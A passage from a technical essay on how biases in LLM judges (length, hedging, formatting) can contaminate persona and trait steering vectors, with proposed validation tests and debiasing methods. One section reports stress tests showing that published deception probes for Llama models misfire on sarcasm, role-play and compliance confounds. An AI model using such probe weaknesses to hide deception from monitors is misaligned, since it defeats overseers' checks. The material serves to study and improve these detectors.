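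These shares are not style weights, because the experiment didn't hold the trait fixed. An instruction to be emotional may change what the model says as well as how it says it, and a more sympathetic answer may really be more agreeable. Without human ratings of the conversations, nobody can separate a justified change in the score from bias. The shares also depend on how strong the instructions were. If GPT-5.2 is conscientious by default, telling it to be conscientious would have little effect.

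The results suggest that a vector is most at risk of picking up a judge's bias when the trait instruction also produces a style the judge rewards. An instruction to be conscientious may also produce rational prose. If it does, a judge that rewards rational prose would keep more of those responses and discard conscientious ones with a more emotional tone. Nagao and colleagues did not extract any vectors, so this last step is an inference.

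The second judge agreed fairly well with the first on conscientiousness, but both may have responded to the same rational tone, so their agreement doesn't show that they measured the trait itself.

### Swapping the judge

The most direct test of a judge's influence is to change only the judge. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did this in an appendix, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both filtering and evaluation while keeping the same prompts, cutoffs, layers and steering strengths. For each of their four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous), the vectors obtained with the two judges had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. They conclude that the directions are robust to the choice of judge.

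Changing the judge moved the "evil" vector far less than changing the text format did, which is the best available evidence that the judge matters little in the standard procedure. The researchers don't say whether both judges filtered the same responses. If they sampled new responses for the second judge, sampling noise also lowered the cosine similarities between the vectors, so the judges themselves made even less difference than those similarities suggest.

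But the earlier model of contrast prompts also predicts a high cosine when two judges differ considerably in bias. The last column below assumes that one judge ignores style and the other has a style weight of 0.5. It uses the share of pairs that passed as the keep rate on each side and leaves the model's other assumptions unchanged.

| Format of the "evil" responses | Pairs that passed the filter | Measured cosine between judges | Cosine predicted by the model |
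|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 72% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Story | 28% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Conversation | 14% | 0.93 | 0.96 |

Despite the close match, the experiment can't rule out that the judges differ by this much, because the contrast prompts do most of the sorting and limit what either judge can change.

The judges' vectors agreed least for the formats where the filter rejected the most responses. This could be because a judge has more influence when fewer responses pass the filter, or because fewer responses mean more sampling noise. Data from three formats and one trait can't separate the two explanations.

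The swap also can't detect a bias that both judges share. In one test of health advice, Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges' scores lay about 10 degrees further from a human reference than another person's did. The four traits are also fairly easy to recognise. A judge can tell that keeping a neighbour's cash is worse than returning it without relying much on style, but style has more room to influence judgements of wisdom.

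A related experiment changed the model that describes a trait instead of the one that filters responses. *Attribute-Based Activation Steering of LLMs for Group-Specific Explanation Generation* (2026) derives steering vectors from attributes that a language model extracts. Replacing Qwen with Llama or Ministral for this step gave vectors with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.96 to the originals, which the paper calls highly aligned. But a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of 37 degrees, larger than the 27 degrees the earlier model predicts when a judge with a style weight of 0.5 does all the sorting.

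A fuller test would use the same set of responses to build a separate vector for each of several judges, one from human labels and one with no filter. No published study appears to have done this. It would take little extra computation if the researcher saved every response's activations, including those of responses a judge rejects, and reused them for each vector.

A comparison vector fitted to human labels could also be biased. *Activations as Features* (2025) fitted directions to human scores for separate qualities of school essays. On five of the eight essay topics, the directions for different qualities had average cosines above 0.8. This could reflect real differences between writers or a halo effect among the human markers. Even if the vectors from human labels and from a judge agreed, they might share a bias. If they differed, the researcher would need to know which labels followed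 the definition of the trait more closely.

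## Which validation checks can detect the bias

Papers on trait vectors usually validate the judge by checking its agreement with people or other judges, and the vector by checking that steering with it raises the trait score. These checks would detect a judge that scored at random or a vector that had no effect. But a judge whose scores rise with length or polish as well as with the trait can pass all of them. Detecting that bias requires tests that vary style and trait separately.

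### Human agreement on clear cases

Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their judge on pairs of responses, one of which it had scored below 20 and the other above 70. Two people compared the responses in each pair. For "evil", one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs (93%) and the other on 29 (97%). Across all four traits, each agreed with the judge on 91% of pairs. Agreement was lowest for humour, at 86–87%.

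The earlier statistical model shows that this rules out little. The table shows how often people would agree with the judge about which of two responses is wiser if people judged wisdom perfectly, length were unrelated to wisdom, and the judge made no random errors.

| Judge's style weight λ | Scores 50 points apart | Scores 10 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 74% |
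| 1 | 89% | 60% |

Agreement on extreme pairs can't distinguish a slightly noisy judge from a badly biased one. A judge that gives length as much weight as wisdom would still match people on 89% of the pairs with a 50-point gap. This doesn't suggest that the judge for "evil" was that biased, because human error could easily explain the few disagreements. Pairs scored 45 and 55 would be more informative, and a cutoff at 50 also separates them.

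Human agreement can also hide a fault in the scoring instructions. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (*Position*, 2026) audited DeceptionBench, a deception test with a reported 97.1% agreement with people. In 27 of its 150 scenarios, at least one version of the prompt left out a fact needed to tell honesty from deception. In one, a client asks the model to show the tax authority a certificate for a $50,000 donation. The judge's notes include the fact that the donation never happened, but the prompt omits it, so the judge could mark a model as deceptive for believing its client. People who rate answers with the same notes could make the same mistake. For a trait like wisdom, raters should therefore use an independent definition rather than the rubric a language model wrote for the judge.

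### Agreement among judges

Scoring the same responses with a second judge can reveal biases specific to the first. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for both poles of each Big Five trait, such as outgoing and solitary. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored the same steered responses. With strong steering towards "inventive", their average scores were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8, respectively, and the judges agreed similarly on the other traits.

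This is good evidence that the results don't depend on one company's judge. However, averages can agree even when judges disagree about individual responses, and all three judges could share a bias. Contreras found that judges' ratings matched chatbots' self-descriptions better than people's ratings did, which is one reason to take the possibility of a shared bias seriously.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide a way to check for the bias. Five language-model judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the correlations between pairs of raters. Its last column corrects for random error by dividing the person–judge correlation by the square root of the product of the person–person and judge–judge correlations. If people and judges measured the same quality and made only independent errors, the corrected value would be 1.

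| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | A person and a judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.67 |
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.83 |

On the first two rubrics, which the researchers class as subjective, the model judges agreed with one another about as well as people agreed with one another, but they agreed much less with people. Most of that gap disappeared on task quality, which depends on constraints that a reader can verify.

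If a shared preference for style explains the whole gap, a corrected value of 0.58 corresponds to a style weight of 1.4 in the earlier model. But the judges could share some other preference, or the people could share one that the judges lack. The figures can't be applied to trait scores because they come from a very different task. The method can be applied to them if at least two people and two judges rate each response.

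A judge also looks better when researchers compare it with the average of several raters instead of a single rater, because the average contains less random error. On task quality, using the average raised the judges' correlation with human scores from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. Mukherjee and colleagues avoid giving the judge this advantage by comparing both the judge and one person with the average of the other two people. They also found that combining more judges moved the scores towards the judges' shared pattern instead of the human one.

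### Blind ratings by experts

Feng and colleagues also compared judges with people, which is stronger evidence than agreement on extreme pairs. Three experts with doctorates in AI or sociology rated 200 moderate and extreme responses from 1 to 5, without seeing the steering strength or anyone else's scores. The scores from GPT-4.1-mini, the judge that most trait-vector studies use, correlated with the experts' mean scores at 0.91 on average, and at 0.88 to 0.94 for individual traits.

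Still, a correlation of 0.91 leaves room for bias. In the earlier model, a judge with a style weight of 0.5 and no random error would have a correlation of 0.89 with perfect human ratings. The experts' average was close to the judge's (3.29 and 3.28), but comparing averages can't reveal a preference for length, since the judge could overrate long responses and underrate short ones by the same amount without changing its average.

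With only 20 responses per trait, a correlation of 0.91 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 0.96. The correct interval is probably wider because the 20 responses answered just five questions.

Each set of 20 also combined four steering strengths, which can inflate the correlation. If steering strength accounted for 90% of the variation in both the judge's and the experts' scores, the correlation would be about 0.9 even if they didn't agree at all about responses at the same strength. Steering strength probably doesn't explain all of the correlation, because it was also high for traits that steering hardly changed. In a separate test, steering moved the average score for "self-interested" only from 4.8 to 20.8 out of 100, yet the judge's correlation with the experts for that trait was 0.89. Correlations within each steering strength would show how well the judge and the experts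 agree when strength is held constant.

Finally, the experts rated only Big Five traits, which leaves out wisdom and manipulation.

### Steering tests that reward the judge's bias

The usual steering test is circular if the judge's stylistic preference is already part of a vector, because steering adds the preferred style and the same judge then gives the output a higher score.

The table uses the earlier model to show how large this effect could be. It compares two steering vectors of equal length, one clean and one from a judge that sorted all the responses with a style weight of 0.5. The same judge scores the results. Trait and style are unrelated, and all changes are in units of the clean vector's effect on wisdom.

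| Vector | Change in wisdom | Change in length | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Contaminated | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.12 |

The contaminated vector adds less wisdom but gets a higher score. In this model, no other vector of the same norm would raise the judge's score more, because it combines wisdom and length in the same proportions as the judge's weights. Choosing a layer by the judge's score, as Zeng and colleagues did, could therefore favour layers where the vector has more of the style that the judge scores highly.

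Moskvoretskii and colleagues show in their appendix on swapping judges how much steering scores can depend on the judge. When they used GPT-4.1-mini for both filtering and scoring, steering conversations with the "evil" vector from conversations gave an average score of about 20 out of 100. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both roles, the score was about 48, although the vectors obtained with the two judges had a cosine of 0.93. The ranking of the three single-format vectors also changed. Averaged over three formats, the conversation vector had the smallest effect with GPT-4.1-mini and the largest with DeepSeek.

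Scoring rules can have a similar effect. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same responses from models trained on narrow data, the share labelled misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether a score exactly at the threshold counted.

Validation could become more circular if researchers also train a model with the vector. Bhalla and colleagues rewarded a model for responses with a high projection on a "playful" vector, then had a language-model judge rate how playful it had become. The ratings rose steadily with the size of the reward. If the vector also contained a style that raised the judge's ratings, training would have amplified that style along with the playfulness, and researchers couldn't tell from the ratings how much of the increase came from each.

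Random vectors are a common control, but they can't detect the bias. Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered with random directions and with vectors computed after shuffling the labels of the responses. The real vectors had effects 3 to 10 times as large, so the effects didn't come only from disturbing the model. But shuffling the labels removes the average difference in style as well as the difference in trait, so a vector contaminated by style would also do much better than this control.

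### Different vectors with the same effect

Even an unbiased measure of the trait can't show that a steering vector is the right one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, explain why. For small changes, a matrix $J$ describes how a change in activations alters the model's output. Some directions $v_0$ have almost no effect on the output, so $Jv_0 \approx 0$. Adding one of them to a steering vector $v$ gives

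$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 \approx Jv$$

The two vectors differ but steer the model in nearly the same way, so measuring its output cannot show which one represents the trait.

They tested this with five traits, including formality and truthfulness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding random directions perpendicular to the steering vector hardly changed its effect, with an average difference of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They also compared the usual difference-of-means vector with one from principal component analysis. The two vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32, but their effects differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations.

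The second result may be less striking than it looks. For sentiment in Llama, the vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and still seemed equivalent. We would see this if neither vector changed sentiment much at that strength. The random directions were also only one unit long, so they would barely change the direction of a much longer steering vector.

A successful steering test doesn't validate a vector for monitoring. Projecting an activation $a$ onto the altered vector $v + v_0$ gives $\langle a, v\rangle + \langle a, v_0\rangle$, and the second term can be large even if $v_0$ has no effect on steering. Two vectors can therefore steer identically but give different readings of the same response.

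Unlike these invisible directions, length and hedging change the output. Word counts can reveal them, but a score for the trait alone may not.

### Stress tests of deception probes

Research on detecting deception has better tests for this kind of problem. Gupta and colleagues tested two previously published probes for Llama 3.3 70B on text that was honest but looked deceptive. One probe had been trained on facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play in which characters had a reason to lie.

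| Text | How it was made to look deceptive without deceiving anyone | How often the probes wrongly fired |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | The model completes a fact with obvious irony | 87–100% |
| Wrong answers only | The user proposes a game in which false answers are the point | 87–100% |
| Recital | The model plays an actor rehearsing a liar's line | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | The character sincerely holds false beliefs | 4% and 96% |
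| Alien | The character describes Earth as a newcomer | Below 36% |
| Paraphrase or translation | The model rewords or translates a lie from a fictional scene | Below 36% |

For the peasant, the 4% is from the probe trained on instructions and the 96% is from the one trained on role-play. Both probes responded to something other than an intention to deceive, but the tests don't fully show what it was. The printed example for the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country, so the probes may have stayed inactive because such answers were often true. The example for recital casts the model as a student with a "fabricated excuse", so the activations could reflect that phrase as well as the line itself.

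von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, controlled the context more carefully. They collected 8,916 responses from three models, half from an ordinary assistant and half from characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a flat-earther. In the original data, the instruction alone reveals which answers are false, because only the characters give false ones. The researchers therefore also placed both answers after the same character instruction, so that only the answer differed.

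They then built three datasets in which a suspected confound pointed the opposite way from truth:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model finds the false answer more probable.
- **Character's belief:** the character privately believes something false, such as 7 × 6 = 13, but has no instruction to say so.
- **Compliance:** the user asks for an answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks this rule and the false one, "[11]", follows it.

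The table shows how well some of the probes separated true from false answers in Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranked every false answer above every true one.

| What the probe was trained on | Original instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
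| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

All five score well in the first column but fall below chance when compliance opposes truth. The same-instruction test matters for trait vectors too, because researchers often record activations with the contrast prompt still in context.

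Passing several stress tests doesn't rule out other confounds. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three confound datasets but scored only 0.171 under the same-instruction test. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that further confounds probably remain.

The same designs would work for evaluative labels. For manipulation, a researcher could use a truthful warning about a real deadline, an actor rehearsing a con artist's lines, and a translation of a scam email. For wisdom, they could collect pairs in which the wiser answer is shorter and blunter, but they would also need a second set in which it is longer and more qualified. A direction that mostly encoded length or hedging would score below 0.5 on the first set. A high score on only the second set would suggest that the direction tracks style, while a low score on both would mean that it is a poor measure of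 wisdom.

### Matched pairs for judge and vector

Matched pairs can measure the size of the bias. The researcher edits only the style of each response, as in the hedging experiment proposed earlier, for example by adding 100 words that repeat the advice. A second edit changes only the trait, for example by replacing good advice with bad advice while keeping the length, tone and number of hedges the same. People should check both kinds of edit.

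The judge scores every version, and the target model processes each one without any instruction to be wise or rash. The researcher projects the model's averaged activations onto the vector, then divides the average change from the style edit by the average change from the trait edit. If adding 100 empty words raises the projection by 0.6 and switching between good and bad advice changes it by 2.0, the padding has 30% as much effect as the change in advice.

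The judge, the contrast prompts or the target model could each cause a change in the projection. To help isolate the judge's effect, the researcher should repeat the calculation with a vector extracted from the same responses without a judge filter.

| Judge's score after the style edit | Projection after the style edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes more than with the unfiltered vector | The filter added the judge's preference to the vector |
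| Changes | Changes as much as with the unfiltered vector | The prompts or the target model account for the style |
| Changes | Doesn't change | The judge is biased, but this vector escaped |
| Doesn't change | Changes | The prompts or the target model account for the style |
| Doesn't change | Doesn't change | No sign of a problem with this feature |

An unfiltered vector is available only when contrast prompts define the two groups. If the judge's labels define the groups, the comparison vector has to come from human labels.

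### Regressing projections on style

A regression can use ordinary responses, which saves the work of rewriting them. It needs responses with human ratings of the trait, a word count, a hedge count and the projection onto the vector. The researcher fits

$$s_i = \alpha_{q(i)} + \beta_T T_i + \beta_L L_i + \beta_H H_i + \text{error}$$

where $s_i$ is the projection of response $i$, $T_i$ its human trait rating, $L_i$ its length and $H_i$ its hedges per 100 words. The term $\alpha_{q(i)}$ is a separate constant for each question, so the regression compares only answers to the same question. In effect, $\beta_L$ shows how the projection changes with length among responses at the same trait level. In the earlier model, $\beta_L/\beta_T$ estimates the style-to-trait ratio, provided that length and ratings are in standard deviations.

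Using the judge's existing score for $T_i$ can reverse the result. Suppose the judge's score is $T + 0.5S$, where $S$ is length, and the judge did all the sorting. The contaminated vector's projection is then also $T + 0.5S$, so the judge's score predicts it perfectly and the coefficient for length is zero. A clean vector's projection is $T$, which equals the judge's score minus $0.5S$, so the coefficient for length is $-0.5$. The clean vector would therefore appear biased against length, and the contaminated one would appear unbiased.

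Human ratings avoid this problem, but noise in them creates another. Suppose that the vector tracks only wisdom, longer answers are somewhat wiser (a correlation of 0.3), and half of the variance in the human ratings is noise. The ratings then control only partly for wisdom, so the regression attributes some of wisdom's effect to length. It would give a style-to-trait ratio of 0.23 when the true ratio is zero. If noise made up only 10% of the variance, the ratio would be 0.03.

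When people barely agree on a trait, a researcher would need many raters per response or a set of responses in which length and trait are uncorrelated. Matched pairs are safer because the researcher controls what differs within each pair.

### Comparing vectors from different judges

Comparing the vectors obtained with different judges shows whether the choice of judge matters. But their cosine is hard to interpret without knowing how much sampling noise alone would lower it. If the noise in each vector is a third as long as the signal, two vectors from the same judge but separate sets of responses would have a cosine of only 0.90.

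A better comparison keeps the responses fixed and randomises the judges' disagreements:

1. Save the activations of every response, including those that a judge rejects.
2. Choose cutoffs so that both judges accept the same number of responses on each side, build a vector from each judge's selection, and compute their cosine.
3. For every response that only one judge accepted, toss a coin to decide which selection it joins. Rebuild both vectors and compute the cosine again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
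4. See where the real cosine falls among the 1,000 shuffled ones. If it is lower than at least 95% of them, the judges disagree systematically about something that the target model represents.

If one judge mostly accepts long answers and the other mostly accepts short ones, the coin tosses mix long and short answers, which raises the cosine between the vectors. If the judges disagreed at random, the cosine would stay about the same.

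The researcher should then subtract one vector from the other and compare the result with known directions for length, hedging and formality. Subtraction removes what the vectors share, so this comparison can reveal a difference in style even when their cosine similarity is high.

Replacing one judge with human labels is the only way this procedure can reveal a bias that all the judges share.

The existing judge swap by Moskvoretskii and colleagues had no such baseline. It also provides little evidence about length bias. The researchers capped every response at 64 tokens because their target models had not learned when to stop writing. With so little room for length to vary, two judges with very different length biases could have selected similar responses.

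### Measuring steered text without the judge

Researchers can fix the circular steering test by adding measurements that don't depend on the judge. They generate responses to the same questions at several steering strengths, including zero. A program counts words, hedges, markers of certainty and formatting, and people rate the trait without knowing which responses were steered. Suppose the judge's wisdom score rises by 30 points while people's ratings rise by 18 on the same scale, and the responses become 40% longer. The 12-point difference is evidence of bias, and the added length is a likely cause.

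A style-only vector can test whether the judge is rewarding length instead of wisdom. Unlike a random vector, it keeps the style while removing the trait. To build one, the researcher takes responses that people rated equally wise and subtracts the average activation of the short ones from that of the long ones. If steering with this vector raises the judge's wisdom score but not people's ratings, the judge is rewarding length.

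Researchers need to count other features besides the one they suspect. Bhalla and colleagues used string searches to measure bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes in a model's output. They trained a separate probe for each feature to discourage it during training. On held-out examples, one of their linear probes for bold text scored 0.96, where 1 is perfect. But when they used such probes to filter training data, the other kinds of formatting became less common too, so the probes were closer to detecting formatting in general. They couldn't have found this from the held-out examples or by counting bold text alone.

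## Removing the bias before and after extraction

If these tests find length in a wisdom vector, the researcher can change the responses, the judge, the labels or the vector itself. Some of these remedies correct only the judge's preference for length, while others also correct length differences that the judge did not cause. The most contaminated case in the first table of angles is a baseline for comparing them. In that case, the judge does all the sorting, its style weight λ is 0.5, and wisdom and length have a correlation ρ of 0.3. The style-to-trait ratio is 0.70, and the vector is 35 degrees from the trait.

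### Balancing the two groups

In the linear model, the difference of means has no length component if both groups have the same mix of lengths. Matching achieves this by pairing each wise response with an unwise one of similar length and dropping the rest. Reweighting keeps every response but gives each length the same total weight in both groups.

In the earlier worked case, a length-biased filter left nine responses on each side. Both methods remove the length gap it created:

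| Method | Responses used per side | Gap in wisdom | Gap in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 9 | 57 points | 89 words |
| Matching | 6 | 60 points | 0 |
| Reweighting | 9 | 60 points | 0 |

If the researcher balances the pool before the judge scores it, wisdom and length become uncorrelated, but the judge can still select for length, so the ratio in the yardstick case falls only from 0.70 to 0.50. Balancing the groups after the judge has sorted them brings the ratio to zero, because every comparison is then between responses of the same length.

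The same method works for hedging and authorship. In the earlier example with two authors, comparing model A's answers only with A's and B's only with B's removes the difference in authorship and leaves a 30-point gap in wisdom. If the researcher matches on several features at once, many combinations of features will be missing from one group. The researcher can then fit a model that predicts a response's group from its style, and give less weight to responses whose group is easy to predict.

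The planted-topic experiment comes closest to measuring the benefit of balanced data, which gave a steering score nearly twice that of skewed data. The figures here for length and hedging are derived from the model.

Balancing can fail in three ways:

- It corrects only features that someone has measured. A general polish that nobody can count stays in the vector.
- It needs overlap. If every wise answer is long and every rash one short, there is nothing to match. Asking for the same length in both contrast prompts helps to prevent this.
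- It can remove part of the trait, since some hedges are justified. Matching on unjustified hedges alone would avoid this, but people would have to identify them.

Formatting bias is simpler to remove, because the researcher can delete the formatting. Soumik had five judges compare the same content in markdown (headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. On a scale from −1 to +1, four judges favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. Two people who read 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik recommends normalising the format before judging or telling the judge to ignore it.

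For a trait vector, the target model should also process the plain-text version of the responses. If only the judge gets plain text, its preference for bullet points can't affect the selection, but the wise responses may still contain more bullet points.

### Changing the judge's instructions

A rubric that lists things a reader can check should leave less room for the judge's own preferences. For wisdom, one item could be whether the response mentions a consequence the user overlooked. Scoring each criterion in a separate call may also help, since this roughly halved the residual halo in Sunkavalli's audit.

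Soumik tested a more general rubric, with scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The table shows how three changes to the prompt affected five judges' agreement with the reference verdicts. The ordinary answers are from MT-Bench, and the adversarial pairs are from LLMBar, where the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

| Change to the prompt | Ordinary answers | Adversarial pairs |
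|---|---|---|
| Rubric | −1.0 to +2.2 points | −8.0 to +2.0 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +0.2 to +7.2 points | 0 to +13.0 points |
| Both, with the answers shown in each order | −0.5 to +11.5 points | −13.0 to +4.0 points |

The rubric alone did little for ordinary answers. Step-by-step reasoning looks like the safest choice. It also reduced the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it made GPT-4o favour longer answers. No prompt change reduced verbosity bias in all five judges.

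A prompt can also improve a judge's agreement with people without reducing its bias. The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement on ordinary answers by 11.5 points, the largest gain on those answers, but Claude's preference for markdown rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. A researcher who chose the prompt by agreement alone would have kept the style bias.

Yin and colleagues tried two remedies that address bias directly. One adds a warning to the prompt that names and describes the bias. The other is self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, checks it for the bias and decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer when the wrong one had false citations or extra length.

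| Bias | Judge | Plain prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| False authority | gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| False authority | Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Length | gpt-oss-120b | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Length | Gemma 4 26B | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

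Self-critique helped in 20 of 21 combinations of judge and bias, but warnings worked better against false authority. Of the 106 authority pairs that Claude first got wrong, the warning fixed 62 and self-critique 28. In a typical failure, the critique correctly described the citation as invented and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

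The critique may need to name the bias. When it referred only to "any systematic bias", Claude's accuracy on the length set was 94.8%, hardly better than with the plain prompt. When it listed seven biases without saying which applied, accuracy was 97.8%. So a list of candidates seems to help, even if the researcher doesn't know which bias is present.

These tests used questions with known answers, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not transfer to subjective judgements. A judge that recognises a false citation in these tests can rely on the facts instead, but a judge rating wisdom has no correct answer to check against. It could also overcorrect by penalising length.

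Even a perfect correction would leave the style that comes with the trait, so the vector in the yardstick case would still be 17 degrees from the trait.

### Steering inside the judge

Researchers can also intervene in the judge's own activations. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score answers from 1 to 10, then changed how the answers were presented but not their content. One change added a note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Others shortened the wording or claimed that an extremist had written the answer.

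Changes meant to make an answer look worse lowered scores much more than flattering changes raised them. Llama-3.1-8B deducted 0.85 points on average for the unflattering changes. GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family as the usual trait-vector judge, deducted 0.36, the least of the seven judges. In separate checks covering six of the seven kinds of change, people rated the original and altered answers as practically equal in quality.

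Xu and colleagues recorded the activations of three open judges at the last token before the score. They subtracted the original answer's activation from the altered answer's, using only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. In Llama, three to five directions accounted for most of the shift that each type of bias produced.

In a steering experiment on three biases, adding a bias's main direction while the judge read an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the score back near its original level. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect. In cross-validation, the correction kept at least 80% of its effect on answers that had not been used to find the direction.

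These directions are in the judge's activations, not the target model's. A researcher can't subtract them from a wisdom vector, because the two models generally have different coordinates. Even if Llama-3.1-8B served as both judge and target, they would describe how the model changes when it is about to give a score, not how it represents length while writing advice. The researcher would have to correct the bias during judging, before the filter.

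Steering requires access to the judge's activations, which outside researchers don't have for GPT-4.1-mini. Xu and colleagues present steering as a test of cause and effect, not as a debiasing method. Their measurements concern general quality, so it is unknown whether the same directions affect a wisdom score.

More modestly, the bias directions may help find suspect scores. A simple classifier that used projections onto these directions predicted which altered answers would lose points, scoring 0.82 on three unfamiliar benchmarks (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). A language model that read only the text scored about 0.63. People could then check a larger share of the suspect responses.

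### Correcting the labels with a human sample

People can't label every response, but a small random sample of human labels can correct the judge's labels on the rest. These human labels change the result, whereas using the sample only to validate the judge would not.

Design-based supervised learning does this with a corrected label for each response. Let $y_i$ be 1 if people would call response $i$ wise and 0 if not. Let $\pi_i$ be the known probability that response $i$ enters the human sample, and let $r_i$ be 1 if it does. A model $\hat g$, fitted on other responses in the sample, predicts the human label from the judge's score. The corrected label, as given by Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, is

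$$\tilde y_i = \hat g_i + \frac{r_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - \hat g_i)$$

Suppose there are ten long, polished responses that people would label 0, for unwise, and $\hat g$ gives each a label of 0.8 because the judge rated them highly. People label one of the ten, so $\pi = 0.1$. The nine unlabelled responses keep their 0.8, and the labelled one gets $0.8 + 10 \times (0 - 0.8) = -7.2$. The ten corrected labels add up to the correct total of zero. A label of −7.2 makes no sense for a single response, but the average is correct however bad $\hat g$ is.

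The corrected difference of means uses these labels as weights on the saved activations of all the responses:

$$v_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde y_i h_i}{\sum_i \tilde y_i} - \frac{\sum_i (1-\tilde y_i)\, h_i}{\sum_i (1-\tilde y_i)}$$

This formula applies the method but is not a published result about trait vectors. It relies on a proof in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) that labels corrected this way are valid in any estimating equation that is linear in the label, apart from a constant. Group averages satisfy that condition. When contrast prompts define the groups, $y_i$ would instead record whether a response follows its instruction, and the researcher would take a weighted average within each group.

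Prediction-powered inference estimates the judge's error on the sample and subtracts it. For a simple proportion, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as the judge's overall rate minus the average gap between the judge's labels and people's. If the judge calls 60% of all responses wise, and its rate on the sample is 10 points above people's, the estimate is 50%. The same idea for a vector is

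$$v_{\text{corrected}} = v_{\text{judge}}^{\text{all}} - \left(v_{\text{judge}}^{\text{sample}} - v_{\text{human}}^{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Both methods estimate the vector that would result if people labelled everything. They remove the judge's preferences even if nobody can name them, which balancing can't do. They don't remove ρ, so the yardstick case again ends at 17 degrees. They also keep any style preferences the human raters have.

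The main difficulty is noise. The variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows when the judge's labels reduce variance. Suppose half the responses are wise, the judge errs equally often in both directions, and the unlabelled set is very large. If the judge and people disagree on 10% of responses, prediction-powered inference has 40% of the variance of using the human sample alone. At 25% disagreement, it has no advantage. Geng and colleagues' judge disagreed with annotators on 27% of responses, although those annotators could also answer "hard to tell". Design-based supervised learning should do somewhat better here, because $\hat g$ can learn how much weight to give the judge's labels.

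Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues compared the two methods on four collections of text, using logistic regressions with five parameters. Both methods became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that, both were on average more accurate than expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two. But on a collection about misinformation, it did worse than both the other method and expert labels alone, and the researchers could not identify why. A trait vector has thousands of coordinates, so 200 labels may well be too few to correct one.

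A noisy correction can also hide a real effect. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) points out that such corrections reduce the risk of false positives but don't explicitly control false negatives. A researcher who finds no trait component after correction should check whether the sample was large enough to detect one.

The sample must also be random. The researcher may sample suspect responses more often, as long as every response has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The human check by Moskvoretskii and colleagues used only responses with extreme scores, so it couldn't support this correction.

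Human labels for wisdom are themselves unreliable, and Chew and Williams extend the method to deal with this. Ordinary annotators label the sample, and an expert decides the correct labels for a random subset. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. In experiments on simulated data and Wikipedia discussions, when the annotators' labels were informative, this reduced error by 10–17% compared with using the expert's decisions alone. The result still reflects the expert's standard of wisdom, including any preference for polished prose.

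### Subtracting a style direction

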